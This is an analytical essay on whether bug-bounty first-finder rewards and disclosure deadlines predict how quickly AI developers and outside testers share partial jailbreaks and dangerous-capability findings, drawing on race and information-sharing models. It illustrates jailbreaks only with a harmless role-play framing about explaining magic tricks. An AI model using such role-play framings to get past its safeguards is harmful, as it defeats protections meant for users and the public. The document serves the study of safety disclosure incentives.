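# Do first-finder rewards in software bug bounties predict how promptly AI developers share partial jailbreak and dangerous-capability findings?

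## Bug bounties, disclosure deadlines and what AI developers would be sharing

A bug bounty is a standing offer by a company to pay outsiders who find security flaws in its products and report them privately. Google has run one for its web services since November 2010, and Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Mozilla run others. Some bug hunters, also called security researchers, do this full time, and others do it alongside a job or a university post. Google paid 632 bug hunters from 68 countries in 2023, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's own records.

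Two rules affect how quickly people report and publish software flaws. Most bounties pay a first-finder reward, which goes only to the first person who submits a valid report of a given flaw. Many finders also set a disclosure deadline, after which they publish the flaw whether or not the company has fixed it. AI developers now have a similar problem with findings about their models, such as ways to get past a model's safeguards or early signs that a model could help someone do serious harm. The question is whether the effects of these rules in software are a good guide to how promptly people will share such findings, particularly unfinished ones.

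### The life of a bug report

The route from discovery to publication is much the same at most large companies. Chromium's *Life of a Security Issue* describes it for the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. A finder files the flaw in the project's issue tracker, ideally with steps to reproduce it and a proof of concept, which is a small file or program that triggers the flaw. Only the finder and a few staff can read the entry. In the next stage, called triage, a security engineer checks that the flaw reproduces, searches for earlier reports of it, rates its severity and assigns it to the developer best placed to fix it. Once the developer has written a fix, a panel decides the reward, taking into account the severity of the flaw, the quality of the report and whether the finder proposed a patch. The project releases the fix to users and credits the finder in the release notes.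 The report becomes public 14 weeks after the developer marks the flaw as fixed.

The order differs at other companies. Microsoft typically takes about two weeks to reproduce and assess a report, and it may pay the finder before it releases a fix. It also asks finders not to share working attack code until 30 days after the fix.

No company sees when a finder discovered a flaw, because its records begin with the report. A flaw that the finder held back for months therefore looks the same in the tracker as one reported immediately, which limits nearly all the field data on delay.

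The first-finder rule comes into play at triage. Google sums it up as "First in, best dressed". A later report of the same flaw is a duplicate and usually earns nothing. Google's *Duplicates*, a page of advice for bug hunters, acknowledges that people lose weeks of work to someone who reported days or hours before them, and in one case seconds before. (HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, does give a consolation of sorts. In HackerOne's *Report States*, a report that leads to a fix adds seven points to the finder's reputation score, and a duplicate of such a report adds two.)

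Companies define "first" differently. According to Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, Chrome counts the first "actionable" report, meaning one with enough evidence for staff to reproduce the flaw. A finder gets nothing if Google's automated testing finds the same flaw within 48 hours of the report. Microsoft is more generous. It pays the first outsider to report a flaw even if its own staff already knew about it but had not yet fixed it, and it may pay something for a duplicate that contains new information.

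The disclosure deadline applies later, between the report and the fix. It is part of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a finder reports a flaw privately to the product's maker and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies. Under the policy described in Project Zero (2019), the maker has 90 days to get a fix to users. If it does, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. If not, the team publishes on day 90, though it may allow up to 14 more days when a fix is about to ship. For flaws that attackers are already using, the limit is seven days. Since July 2025, under a change that Willis (2025) introduced as a trial, the team has also announced each report within about a week, naming the maker and the product.

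Anthropic, the AI developer, also reports flaws in other people's software. For serious flaws, it will cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for reports sent from January 1, 2027, according to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. The company says that when one AI model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. If that is right, bug hunters also face a higher risk of duplicate reports than they used to.

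A finder cannot always both set a disclosure deadline and collect a bounty. Under Microsoft's terms, updated on November 20, 2026, anyone who imposes a timeline for the fix at any point in the case forfeits the bounty. Project Zero's researchers are Google employees and can set deadlines without giving up their pay, but a freelance hunter reporting to Microsoft has to choose. So the evidence on rewards and the evidence on deadlines come, to some extent, from people in different positions.

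### Why paying only the first finder pushes two ways

Suppose a bug hunter, Ada, finds a small flaw in a webmail service. An attacker could use it only after getting past another barrier, so the flaw alone pays $1,000. If Ada also found a way past the barrier, she would have a complete attack, which hunters call a chain and which pays $10,000. She gives herself a 30% chance of finding one in the next six weeks. Someone else may report the small flaw in the meantime, in which case, to keep the example simple, she gets nothing.

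Suppose first that the company pays once for the small flaw and will not add to the payment later. Reporting today earns Ada $1,000. If she waits and nobody overtakes her, she earns on average 0.3 × $10,000 + 0.7 × $1,000, which is $3,700. Waiting therefore pays better unless the chance of being overtaken is above 73%. Had the chain been worth only $2,000, the average would be $1,300, and a 23% chance of a duplicate would be enough to make her report today. In general, with *v* for the price of the small flaw, *V* for the price of the chain, *p* for her chance of completing it and *q* for the chance that someone reports first, she does better to wait when

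(1 − *q*) × [*pV* + (1 − *p*)*v*] > *v*.

A bounty hunter with a complete finding gains nothing by waiting, and she has a reason to report at once if someone else might report it first. The same first-finder reward can lead Ada, whose finding is incomplete, to withhold it for six weeks.

The prices are plausible. Google's *Lateral Escalation*, an older page of worked examples, lists a reward of $1,337 for a flaw that is useful only with a second one, and a total of $9,470 for the pair.

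Google addresses this problem by letting the finder report the first piece and claim the chain bonus later. Ada would collect her $1,000 now and keep a 30% chance of another $9,000. She would still make $3,700 on average, but with no risk that a rival takes the first piece from her. Chromium makes a comparable offer and expects the working exploit within about six weeks of the report. Microsoft allows 90 days, although the extra payment is at its discretion. However, a finder may not trust a discretionary payment, and the company may fix the first flaw before she has found the second, leaving her with no chain to demonstrate. For Chrome, a report with too little detail to reproduce the flaw also does not protect her claim against later finders.

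Google once tried to design a contest that encouraged early filing. In hacking contests such as Pwn2Own, Sophos (2016) explained, an entrant may need several exploits, spend months perfecting them and keep them all private until the day. If the last one fails, the entrant may decide to keep the others private. The Project Zero Prize, which Silvanovich (2016) announced that September, offered $200,000 for an attack that could take over Android phones using only a phone number and an email address. Silvanovich told entrants to "file early and file often": they were to file each bug as they found it over six months, and only the first person to file a bug could use it in an entry.

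Nobody filed a valid bug. Silvanovich (2017) reported that some participants had saved their bugs for other contests, accepting the risk that someone else might report them first. Her account rests on conversations with participants and gives no numbers, and she also blames the difficulty of the task and perhaps the size of the prize. Still, it corrects the simple version of Ada's story, because the other contests paid less but were easier to win, since they allowed attacks in which the victim clicks a link. The formula uses *pV*, the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a smaller prize can be worth more to the finder. An offer to add to the reward for an early report also does little when the finder has a more promising use for the bug elsewhere.

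Google's changes in 2026 have probably widened the gap between rewards for small findings and complete ones. SecurityWeek reported that payments for single Chrome bugs may fall while a full chain still earns up to $250,000. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* describes a higher top reward for attacks on Pixel phones and adjusted rewards for simpler reports. A surge of AI-driven submissions prompted the Chrome cuts. Markovic's (2026) *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* reports that Google's open-source bounty stopped taking reports of product flaws from October 1 because the great majority of the automated ones were invalid. For Ada, halving the payment for the small flaw would raise the threshold at which she reports from 73% to 85%. But hunters with AI tools also make it more likely that someone overtakes her, and it is not obvious which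 effect is bigger.

### What there is to share about an AI model

For a harmless illustration, imagine a developer that has trained its model to refuse to explain conjuring tricks.

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give answers its safeguards should block. Suppose a model should refuse to reveal how magic tricks work, but it explains the vanishing coin when a user asks for a scene in which a retiring magician teaches the trick to an apprentice. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden questions, as this one would if the same scene also worked for card tricks, rope tricks and forty others.

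A dangerous-capability finding is evidence that a model can give serious help with large-scale harm, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack, whether or not it would normally refuse. The counterpart in conjuring would be a test in which the model, with its safeguards switched off, invents an illusion that professional magicians cannot work out.

A partial result is a finding that is useful but incomplete. The magician scene might work on eight tricks out of fifty, or the model might design the first half of a new illusion and then get stuck. Either result would be worth knowing about if you were a developer, and either might lead to a bigger finding with another month's work, so its finder is in roughly the same position as Ada was.

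Jailbreaks resemble software bugs more closely than capability findings do, because staff can reproduce a jailbreak and try to block it. Duplicates are harder to identify than they are for software bugs, however. If one person frames a request as a play and another frames it as a letter to a grandchild, the developer has to judge whether both exploit the same weakness. Capability findings fit the bug-report process less well. A developer can add safeguards, restrict access or delay a release, but no patch would resolve the problem in everyone's view, and a disclosure deadline needs an agreed point of resolution.

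### Who tells whom

Who shares the finding makes a large difference. In one case, an outsider reports to a single AI developer. This is close to an ordinary bug bounty, with a reward, triage and a company that can act on the report. The developer may also control when the finding is published. In its bounty policy, for example, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company gives written permission.

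In the other case, one developer reports a finding to its competitors. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a process through which developers disclose significant risks and remedies to each other, and compares it to coordinated disclosure in software. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, agreed in March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities, threats, and worrying capabilities.

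The analogy with software is weaker here than it looks. A bug hunter reports a flaw to a company because the company can fix it and will pay for the report. A developer that finds a jailbreak in its own model can fix the model without telling anyone. Sharing the finding helps competitors' users, but it may also reveal to competitors something about how the model works or how far the developer's research has got. Ada's sum could still describe the decision if something else replaced the prize, perhaps a product launch or a research lead. Even then, there is no reason to expect the numbers to resemble those in a bounty table.

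### Three predictions from software

The first prediction is that first-finder rewards speed up complete reports. The reasoning is Ada's calculation applied to a finding that is already complete. There is little direct evidence for this prediction. When Google raised its top rewards by up to 200% in July 2024, Wang and colleagues found that it received more high-value bugs, from both established and new hunters. But Google kept its first-finder rule unchanged, so the study doesn't test the effect of that rule. The study also dates each bug by its report, so it doesn't show whether hunters who already had a bug sent it in sooner.

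Software bug bounties also suggest that finders hold back partial results when the final prize is much larger and they have a fair chance of winning it. They should do this less where a company pays for the first piece and lets the finder add the rest. In principle, this can be tested with outside finders, because an AI developer can choose whether to pay for partial jailbreaks or only for universal ones. Competing developers have no set prices for each other's findings, so the prediction for them depends on what a developer expects to gain by finishing the work alone.

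The last prediction is that deadlines speed up the party that must act, but not the finder. Project Zero adopted its deadline because, when makers chose the date themselves, many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The deadline runs from when the maker receives the report, so it puts no pressure on someone who has found a flaw and told nobody. A developer with a finding about its own model is both the finder and the party that must act, and no outsider knows of the finding and can set a deadline. A reporting deadline, the time a law gives a company to notify an authority, could put pressure on that developer, but only if it runs from when the company learns of the problem and the law covers findings as well as incidents.

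## Models of when a competitor in a race reveals a partial result

Ada's calculation treated the chance that someone overtakes her as fixed. In practice, that chance depends on what other hunters do with their own unfinished findings, and they may be making the same calculation about her. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have modeled this situation, mostly for academic research, where the first person to publish a result gets the credit. A few of the models deal with bug bounties.

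### A race with two steps

Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, model a project as a set of steps, some of which must be finished before others can start. Each step has a fixed reward, which goes to the first competitor who shares its solution publicly. A competitor who solves a step can share the solution at once, which secures the reward but lets the others catch up. Or she can keep it and start on the next step while the others are still working on the one she solved.

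The time a competitor needs for a step follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of solving the step in the next hour is the same however long the competitor has already spent on it. The average time depends on the competitor's ability and how easy the step is.

In their simplest example, two equally able people race through two steps, the first twice as easy as the second. Suppose Ada and Ben are racing, the first step takes one person two weeks on average and the second takes four, and the rewards for the steps are *R*₁ and *R*₂. If both share the first step as soon as they finish it, each has an even chance of winning each reward, so each earns (*R*₁ + *R*₂)/2 on average.

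Now suppose that Ada says nothing until she has solved both steps, while Ben still shares at once. There are three possibilities.

- Ada solves the first step before Ben (a chance of 1/2) and then finishes the second before he finishes the first. Her remaining step is half as easy as his, so the chance of this is 1/3. She collects both rewards, which adds 1/2 × 1/3 × (*R*₁ + *R*₂), or (*R*₁ + *R*₂)/6, to her average.
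- Ada solves the first step before Ben, but he catches up before she has finished the second (a chance of 2/3). He shares the first step and takes *R*₁. They are now level, so she wins *R*₂ half the time. This adds 1/2 × 2/3 × *R*₂/2, or *R*₂/6.
- Ben solves the first step before Ada and shares it. They are level again, which adds 1/2 × *R*₂/2, or *R*₂/4.

The total is (2*R*₁ + 7*R*₂)/12. (Banerjee and colleagues omit the first factor of 1/2 from the second line, but their total is correct.) Subtracting what Ada would earn by sharing leaves (*R*₂ − 4*R*₁)/12, so withholding pays better when the second reward is more than four times the first.

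Ada's small flaw was worth $1,000 and completing the chain was worth another $9,000, so withholding is the better strategy here. The table gives average earnings, with Ada's first.

| | Ben shares at once | Ben withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada shares at once** | $5,000 / $5,000 | $4,583 / $5,417 |
| **Ada withholds** | $5,417 / $4,583 | $5,000 / $5,000 |

Each of them does better by withholding, whatever the other does. But when both withhold, each is back at $5,000, so neither gains anything, and people waiting to hear about the first step lose out. With the average times above, they hear about the first step after one week and the complete solution after three weeks if both competitors share. If both withhold, they hear about both after about three weeks and five days. Withholding therefore delays the partial result much more than the final one.

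While Ada keeps the first step to herself, Ben solves it at a rate of once every two weeks, so she loses an average of $500 a week in expected reward. She finishes the second step at a rate of once every four weeks. If she does so while Ben is still on the first, she wins the whole $9,000, whereas sharing would have given her an even chance of it. Keeping quiet therefore gains her $4,500 at a rate of once every four weeks, or $1,125 a week, which is more than the $500 she loses, so she doesn't share. If the second reward were $3,000, the gain would be only $375 a week and she would share. At $4,000, the gain and the loss are both $500 a week, which is the threshold again.

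### More competitors, more steps

For any number of steps in a line, Banerjee and colleagues show that sharing at once is an equilibrium if, for every earlier step and every later one,

(earlier reward × earlier ease) / (later reward × later ease) ≥ the strongest competitor's share of everyone's total ability.

An equilibrium here means that no competitor gains by withholding while everyone else shares. The formula assumes that a more able competitor is faster at every step by the same factor. Two equal competitors each have half the total ability, and the first step in the example is twice as easy, so the condition becomes 2*R*₁/*R*₂ ≥ 1/2, which again means that *R*₂ can be at most four times *R*₁.

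With ten equal competitors, each has a tenth of the total ability, and the second reward could be 20 times the first before anyone withheld. At Ada's prices, five equal competitors would be enough to make her share, but four would not. If one competitor has 80% of the ability, the second reward can be only 2.5 times the first before that competitor withholds. The strongest competitor is the most tempted to withhold because the others are unlikely to catch up.

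A payer who sets rewards in proportion to difficulty always meets the condition, because the fraction then equals one and no competitor's share of the total ability can exceed one. In the example, the payer would offer twice as much for the second step as for the first. With two equally able competitors, the condition still holds if the payer misjudges the ease of each step by up to a third.

Organised competitors may form groups that pool findings privately. To prevent any group from gaining this way, the right-hand side of the condition has to rise to the share of ability held by everyone except the weakest competitor. With five equal competitors, it rises from 20% to 80%, and the maximum reward for the second step falls from ten times the first reward to 2.5 times.

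Second, the general proof does not rule out other equilibria in which people withhold. Banerjee and colleagues address this by assuming that some competitors commit to sharing before the race begins. If this group's combined ability is at least equal to that of any one competitor, rewards proportional to difficulty make sharing the only equilibrium. Their example is the Polymath project, in which a core group of mathematicians committed to working on open problems in public and others then joined.

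If the payer rewards only the last step, a competitor loses nothing by withholding earlier steps, and revealing them would only help rivals. Suppose ten equally able people face ten steps that each take one person a week on average. They finish in an average of one week if they all share, but if they all withhold, the fastest takes nearly six weeks on average, and no results are revealed until then. An AI bounty that paid only for universal jailbreaks would have this structure.

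Many projects branch, so that several steps are open at once. The condition for sharing is then stricter, because reward multiplied by ease has to be at least as large for an earlier step as for a later one, with no allowance for the number of competitors. Rewards that ensure sharing can also make everyone work on the same step, which is inefficient when people have different specialities. Suppose ten specialists each need an average of one week for their own step and nine weeks for anyone else's. Working together on one step at a time takes them five weeks on average, while splitting up by speciality takes less than three. A payer who wants testers to try many kinds of jailbreak might therefore care about this crowding as well as about how quickly findings are reported.

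### Waiting for the price to rise

A finder with a complete bug may also wait if she expects the company to pay more later. *Inter-Temporal Reward Strategies in the Presence of Strategic Ethical Hackers* (Hou, Wang and Zeng, 2024) studies a bounty with two periods. The company announces both rewards at the start, a lower one for bugs reported in the first period and a higher one for bugs first reported in the second.

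Consider a hacker who has found the bug early, and let *q* be the chance that her rival also finds it in the first period. If the rival would report at once, waiting pays when

(1 − *q*) × later reward > early reward.

This is Ada's formula with the larger prize guaranteed to anyone who isn't overtaken.

Hou and colleagues illustrate the model with an early reward of 200, which can be read as dollars, and two hackers. The skilled one has a 35% chance of finding the bug in the first period, and the less skilled one has a 20% chance. Against a rival who reports promptly, the skilled hacker does better by waiting if the later reward exceeds $250. The less skilled hacker needs about $308, because his rival is more likely to find the bug. If the later reward is $280, waiting is worth 0.8 × $280, or $224, to her, so she waits even if she expects him to report promptly. Waiting against a prompt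 reporter would be worth only $182 to him, less than the early reward. But he can work out that she will wait, so he waits too.

At $240 the outcome is less clear because there are three equilibria: both hackers report immediately, both wait, or each reports immediately with some probability. To find that probability, Hou and colleagues divide (1 − early reward/later reward) by the hacker's own chance of finding the bug early. In this third equilibrium, the skilled hacker reports immediately 48% of the time and the less skilled one 83% of the time. Hou and colleagues base their finding that more skilled hackers delay more on this difference.

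I would put more weight on the simple thresholds of $250 and $308 than on these percentages.

In the third equilibrium, each hacker's probability of reporting at once has to leave the other indifferent between reporting and waiting, and this has odd consequences. Raising the later reward from $210 to $240 increases the skilled hacker's probability of reporting at once from 14% to 48%, but above $250 she never does. Adding competitors makes each of them less likely to report at once, whereas in the step-by-step race it makes them more likely to. As in that race, the reward above which everyone waits rises with the number of competitors.

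The model also differs from a real first-finder reward in that it pays both hackers the later reward if both wait. Suppose instead that the company pays only one, and each has an even chance of filing first when the second period opens. With a later reward of $240, the less skilled hacker can expect 0.65 × $240 + 0.35 × $120, or $198, from waiting, so he would rather take $200 today. Once he reports promptly, waiting is worth only $192 to the skilled hacker, so she reports promptly too. A strict first-finder rule therefore removes the equilibrium in which both wait, at least for a modest rise in price.

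Hackers have no reason to wait for a higher reward if it stays flat, and they have a reason to hurry if it falls. But according to Hou and colleagues, a flat reward has to start higher to attract the same people, and under a falling reward they may stop looking after the first period. If the only two hackers who could find the bug work together and the reward is rising, they always wait, because nobody else can report it first.

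All of this depends on hackers knowing that the reward will rise. If a company raises its rewards without warning, hackers had no reason to wait for the increase, although they may start to expect another.

### Sharing unfinished results in science

Philosophers of science also disagree about whether scientists competing to be first have reason to share partial results. Michael Strevens argues that rewarding only the first discoverer encourages scientists to publish finished discoveries quickly but keep everything secret until then. All scientists would be better off if everyone shared, but each has a reason not to, so they need something like a social contract. In *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, Heesen (2017) argues instead that self-interest is often enough to make scientists share if they can claim credit for intermediate results. ("Communism" is the sociologist Robert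 Merton's name for the norm that scientific findings belong to the community.)

Heesen independently developed essentially the same race model as Banerjee and colleagues. He proves a stronger result, but under a narrower condition. When credit is proportional to difficulty, or tilted towards the earlier steps, sharing each step immediately is the only equilibrium, and anyone who departs from it does strictly worse. He gives the proofs in a companion paper, *The Incentive to Share in the Intermediate Results Game* (Heesen, 2017). He also shows that scientists can learn to share without much calculation. If they occasionally try the other strategy and keep it when it earns more credit, they will eventually share most of the time. However, this learning takes many rounds of the same game, and people who look for serious flaws in AI models may not get many.

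One of Heesen's examples shows how much depends on the condition. Two equally fast scientists compete over two steps worth 16 units of credit each, and the second step takes a third as long as the first. If both share, each earns 16. If only one shares, that scientist earns 15 and the one who withholds earns 17, so both withhold. Work on a jailbreak could easily follow this pattern. Finding a prompt that works on eight magic tricks might take a month, and extending it to the other 42 might take an afternoon. Equal pay for the two parts would then not lead the finder to report the first part early, though the delay would be short.

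*Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?* (Boyer, 2013) starts from the invention of the laser. In 1958 Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published the principle and applied for a patent. A rival, Gordon Gould, filed a similar application in March 1959, and the patent office refused it because Schawlow and Townes had been first. But their publication also set off a race to build a working laser and helped the other entrants. Theodore Maiman won that race in May 1960, and Schawlow and Townes probably lost it because they had published early.

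In Boyer's model two equally able scientists work through a chain of steps, with a fixed chance *p* of solving the current step in each period. When all steps are equally hard and equally valuable, publishing each one immediately beats saving them for the end. With two steps of different value, a scientist should withhold the first if

second reward > (2 − *p*)/(1 − *p*) × first reward.

For hard research, where *p* is small, the multiplier is close to two. For example, it is 2.1 when *p* is 10%. The same formula applies to difficulty. When the rewards are equal, a scientist should withhold the first step if the chance of solving the second is more than about twice the chance of solving the first.

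The same logic gives a threshold of two in Boyer's model, where the steps are equally hard, and four in Ada's race, where the first step is twice as easy. The easier first step doubles the rate at which a rival catches up, so the second reward has to be twice as large again to justify the risk of withholding the first result. Heesen and Boyer therefore disagree mostly about what research is like in practice. Heesen thinks researchers have an incentive to share in many if not most situations, while Boyer thinks science is full of preliminary steps that earn little and lead to something valuable. Bug bounties look more like Boyer's description, at least where a chain of flaws pays many times as much as the first flaw alone.

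Small results are a further difficulty because Heesen's argument covers only results large enough to publish. He accepts that scientists share smaller results much less readily, and he proposes giving credit for them. Boyer suggests that when steps vary in value, scientists will bundle small ones with the next step until the bundles have similar value, and then publish each bundle promptly. If AI testers did the same, someone who found a series of minor weaknesses would report them together, later than the developer would like.

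These models also assume that everyone stays in the race to the end. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) lets people choose whether to work on each step, at a fixed cost for joining. In its example, two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, want to know how a bacterium spread from songbirds to ducks. Daniela works faster. The first step is worth 60 and the second 30, and joining the second costs 6. If they publish partial results, both work on the first step, but Elton drops out of the second because his chance of beating Daniela is too small to justify the cost. If only the complete answer counts, he has to commit to both steps or neither, and he chooses both.

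With the numbers Bergstrom and colleagues use, the full answer takes 2.44 units of time on average when the scientists publish partial results and 2.31 when they don't. Sharing can therefore slow the solution, though here by only about 5%. They also conclude that society is better off without the partial results, with welfare of 55.28 without them and 51.03 with them.

 

Those two welfare figures do not follow from the paper's formula and stated costs, which give about 54 with publication and about 45 without. This reverses the ranking, because Elton's extra work costs more than the small gain in speed is worth. The result about speed still holds.

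Their conditions for publishing at once are close to what one would expect from Ada's weekly sum. A scientist publishes immediately when the step she has solved is valuable or easy, when she has many or strong competitors, or when she is relatively weak. She is also more likely to do so if she has few other uses for her time.

### When withholding carries no risk

A first-finder reward discourages withholding only if someone else could claim it first. In *Enter the Hydra*, Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues (2018) study smart contracts, a setting where this condition can fail. Smart contracts are small programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. The paper proposes running several independently written versions of a contract side by side. A flaw in one version will usually make its output differ from the others, and the system then automatically pays a bounty to whoever exposed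 the difference. A thief would need a flaw that works against all the versions, so a flaw in only one is a partial result, and the bounty gives the thief a reason to disclose it.

However, other users of a blockchain can often see a claim shortly before it takes effect. An attacker who has withheld the same bug can wait for an honest finder's claim to appear, then push a rival claim ahead of it. In Ada's formula, *q* falls to zero, so even a small hope of a larger prize is enough to justify waiting. Breidenbach and colleagues propose fixing this with "submarine commitments", which let a finder register a claim in a form that onlookers cannot recognise and reveal it later.

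An ordinary bug bounty doesn't have this weakness, since hunters cannot read each other's reports. Competing AI developers might, because a developer could keep a finding to itself until another developer shares the same one, and then announce that it had known for months. Unless the developers have an agreed way to record who found what and when, a developer would lose little by sharing second.

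### From public races to private reports

Most of these models assume that when someone shares a step, every competitor learns how to solve it, but competitors learn nothing from a report to a private bounty. If Ada reports her first flaw to the webmail company, Ben still has to find it himself, and she keeps her lead on the second. Her main reason for withholding in the step-by-step race therefore doesn't apply here, but she has a different reason to withhold, because the company may fix the first flaw before she completes the chain.

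The earlier figures can be adapted to this case. Ada still has her 30% chance of the extra $9,000. Let *f* be the chance that a fix stops her from completing a chain she would otherwise have found. If she reports now and claims the rest later, she earns $1,000 + (1 − *f*) × $2,700 on average. If she waits, she earns (1 − *q*) × $3,700. Reporting is better when

*q* > 0.73 × *f*.

If there is a 50% chance that a fix would stop her, she reports only if the chance of a duplicate is above about 36%. If the company promises to judge the chain against the software as it was on the day of her first report, *f* is zero and she reports if there is any risk of a duplicate. An AI developer could make a similar promise by letting a tester finish a jailbreak on an older copy of the model. This may be cheaper than paying for partial results in proportion to their difficulty, and the developer wouldn't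 need to know how difficult they were.

The models also assume that competitors know what the steps are, but Ada does not know whether a second flaw exists. Suppose that she and Ben are back in the public race, with $1,000 for the first step and $9,000 for the second, and that she thinks there is an even chance that the second step is possible. Her gain from withholding the first step falls from $1,125 a week to about $560, which is still slightly more than the $500 a week she risks. But each day without success makes her less confident, and after about six days she would do better to share. This kind of uncertainty therefore shortens the long delay that the original model predicts.

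The same reasoning applies to partial findings about AI. Someone with a prompt that works on eight questions out of fifty may have no idea whether a universal jailbreak is a day away or doesn't exist. The steps also don't follow a clear order, since a different approach might work on all fifty questions without using the first prompt.

Fixed rewards are another simplification, because a hunter who doubts that a bounty panel will pay the bonus for a chain has less to gain by holding out for one. Boyer's threshold and Ada's calculation also assume that a finder cares only about average earnings, but a freelance hunter who needs the money might take the certain $1,000 when a salaried researcher would gamble. For AI findings, the gap between partial and full rewards depends on each developer's terms.

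When AI developers share findings with each other, the situation is closer to the public race in that competitors learn what the finder knows. The payoffs fit less well, because nobody pays a developer a fixed sum for sharing an early sign of a dangerous capability. A model in which the first step earns nothing predicts that a self-interested developer would withhold such a finding.

Repeated dealings could change that prediction. Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues (2009), in *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Academic Scientists*, distinguish between telling a whole community about a result and giving data or materials to one particular scientist. In their model of one-to-one sharing, both scientists would gain if both shared, but neither shares unless they expect to deal with each other again. Sharing then depends on how likely they are to meet again, how large the prize is and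 how well each could use what the other provides. A few large AI developers that expect to need each other's warnings for years have a reason to share that competitors who meet only once do not. That reason weakens if one developer expects to get so far ahead that it no longer needs the others.

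## Models of rival firms sharing security findings, and how AI developers differ from bug hunters

In 1998 the US government began encouraging industries to set up information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), through which competing firms could tell each other about attacks and weaknesses. Economists then asked why a firm would tell a competitor anything useful. The firms in their models earn money from customers, not from being first to find a weakness, so a finding matters because it changes their security costs and who buys from them.

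### When sharing lets a rival do less

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each spend money to protect their data and tell each other a fraction of what they learn. In the simplest version, if a firm shares half of what it learns, each dollar it spends gives its rival the same protection as 50 cents of the rival's own spending.

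Suppose two firms, Acorn and Birch, would each spend $10 million a year on security if neither shared anything. Each can share half of what it learns or nothing. The table gives their spending in millions, with Acorn's first. Both firms end up equally secure in all four cases, so the firm that spends less is better off.

| | Birch shares half | Birch shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Acorn shares half** | $6.67 / $6.67 | $10 / $5 |
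| **Acorn shares nothing** | $5 / $10 | $10 / $10 |

Both firms save $3.33 million if they share. But if Acorn then stops, Birch has to do all its own security work again and raises its spending to $10 million. Birch still passes on half of what it learns, and there is now more of it, so Acorn can cut its own spending to $5 million. In general, if Acorn shares a fraction *a* and Birch a fraction *b*, Acorn spends

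$10 million × (1 − *b*) / (1 − *ab*),

which rises with *a* as long as Birch is sharing something. Gordon and colleagues conclude that without further incentives neither firm shares. (They call this the only equilibrium. In the example, one-sided sharing is an equilibrium too, because Acorn spends $10 million against a silent Birch whatever it does.)

The result depends on shared findings replacing the rival's own work. If a finding instead made Birch's testing more productive, Birch would spend more, Acorn would get more back, and Acorn would want to share. Gordon and colleagues consider this unrealistic for ordinary security spending, but it is easier to imagine with a partial jailbreak. A rival that learned that a scene about a retiring magician works on eight tricks out of fifty would know where to look, and its next week of testing might be more productive.

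Acorn also gains from silence only if Birch notices it, because in the model each firm learns how much the other will share before setting its own security budget. If Acorn withholds one finding after Birch has set its budget, Birch doesn't react and Acorn gains nothing. The model is therefore better at explaining why firms would agree to a weak sharing arrangement than why a developer would withhold a particular jailbreak. Even a small cost of sharing, such as a lawyer's time, could sway a developer's decision about a single jailbreak.

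Even when firms share findings, they may not become more secure. In another example from the paper, a firm that receives its rival's findings cuts its own security spending so much that its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits financially because it saves more than the extra risk costs. AI developers that receive each other's jailbreaks could likewise do less testing of their own.

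Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each firm for the other's actual losses from breaches, minus a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if both shared fully. Acorn would then care about Birch's losses as much as its own. An AI version would need a way to price the harm from a jailbreak, which is much harder than adding up the cost of a stolen customer database.

Evidence from the time loosely fits the model's pessimistic prediction. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, about 48% of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it told an ISAC. Fear of bad publicity would produce the same pattern.

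### When sharing changes prices

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by adding customers and prices. Two firms first choose how much to spend on security and how much to share, then set prices. A firm that shares risks leaks about its weaknesses, which would drive away customers. Its rival becomes more attractive because customers have more confidence in a firm that learns from a competitor's mistakes.

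Both effects seem to hurt the firm that shares, but it also gains some customers, because a rival with keener customers will raise its price and some of them will then switch to the sharer.

Suppose Acorn and Birch would each have 100 customers if both charged nothing. A firm loses one customer for every dollar it adds to its price and gains half a customer for every dollar its rival adds. If Acorn shares half its findings, Birch gains 10 customers and Acorn loses 1.25 because of fear of leaks. The table shows profits before subtracting the cost of security, which is the same in every case.

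| | Birch shares half | Birch shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Acorn shares half** | $5,256 / $5,256 | $4,534 / $5,160 |
| **Acorn shares nothing** | $5,160 / $4,534 | $4,444 / $4,444 |

Acorn now does better by sharing, whatever Birch does. If only Acorn shares, Birch raises its price from about $67 to $72. Acorn gains about 2.6 customers from that increase, more than it loses to fear of leaks. If prices were fixed, Acorn would lose 1.25 customers by sharing, so it would not share.

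Neither firm shares unless sharing makes customers more willing to buy from the rival. Close competitors share more because they have more to gain from softening price competition. If the loss from leaks grows with the square of the amount shared, as in an example Gal-Or and Ghose give, then with the numbers above it is best to share half. A firm that gained 0.8 of a customer for each dollar its rival added to its price would share 80%, and one that gained only 0.2 would share 20%.

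Sharing and security spending also reinforce each other here, as long as one firm's spending doesn't take too many customers from the other. A firm that spends more has more to share, and its rival responds by spending and sharing more. A firm that commits to sharing before its rival decides therefore shares more than it would if both chose at once, and both firms earn more.

The encouraging result weakens when the cost of security grows with sales. Shared findings then lower the rival's cost per sale, so the rival can cut its price, and the incentive to free-ride can return. An AI developer that runs a safety filter on every answer has this kind of cost. Developers also compete on how capable their models are and how soon they release them, so they may gain little from higher prices.

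### Unfinished ideas that a rival can improve

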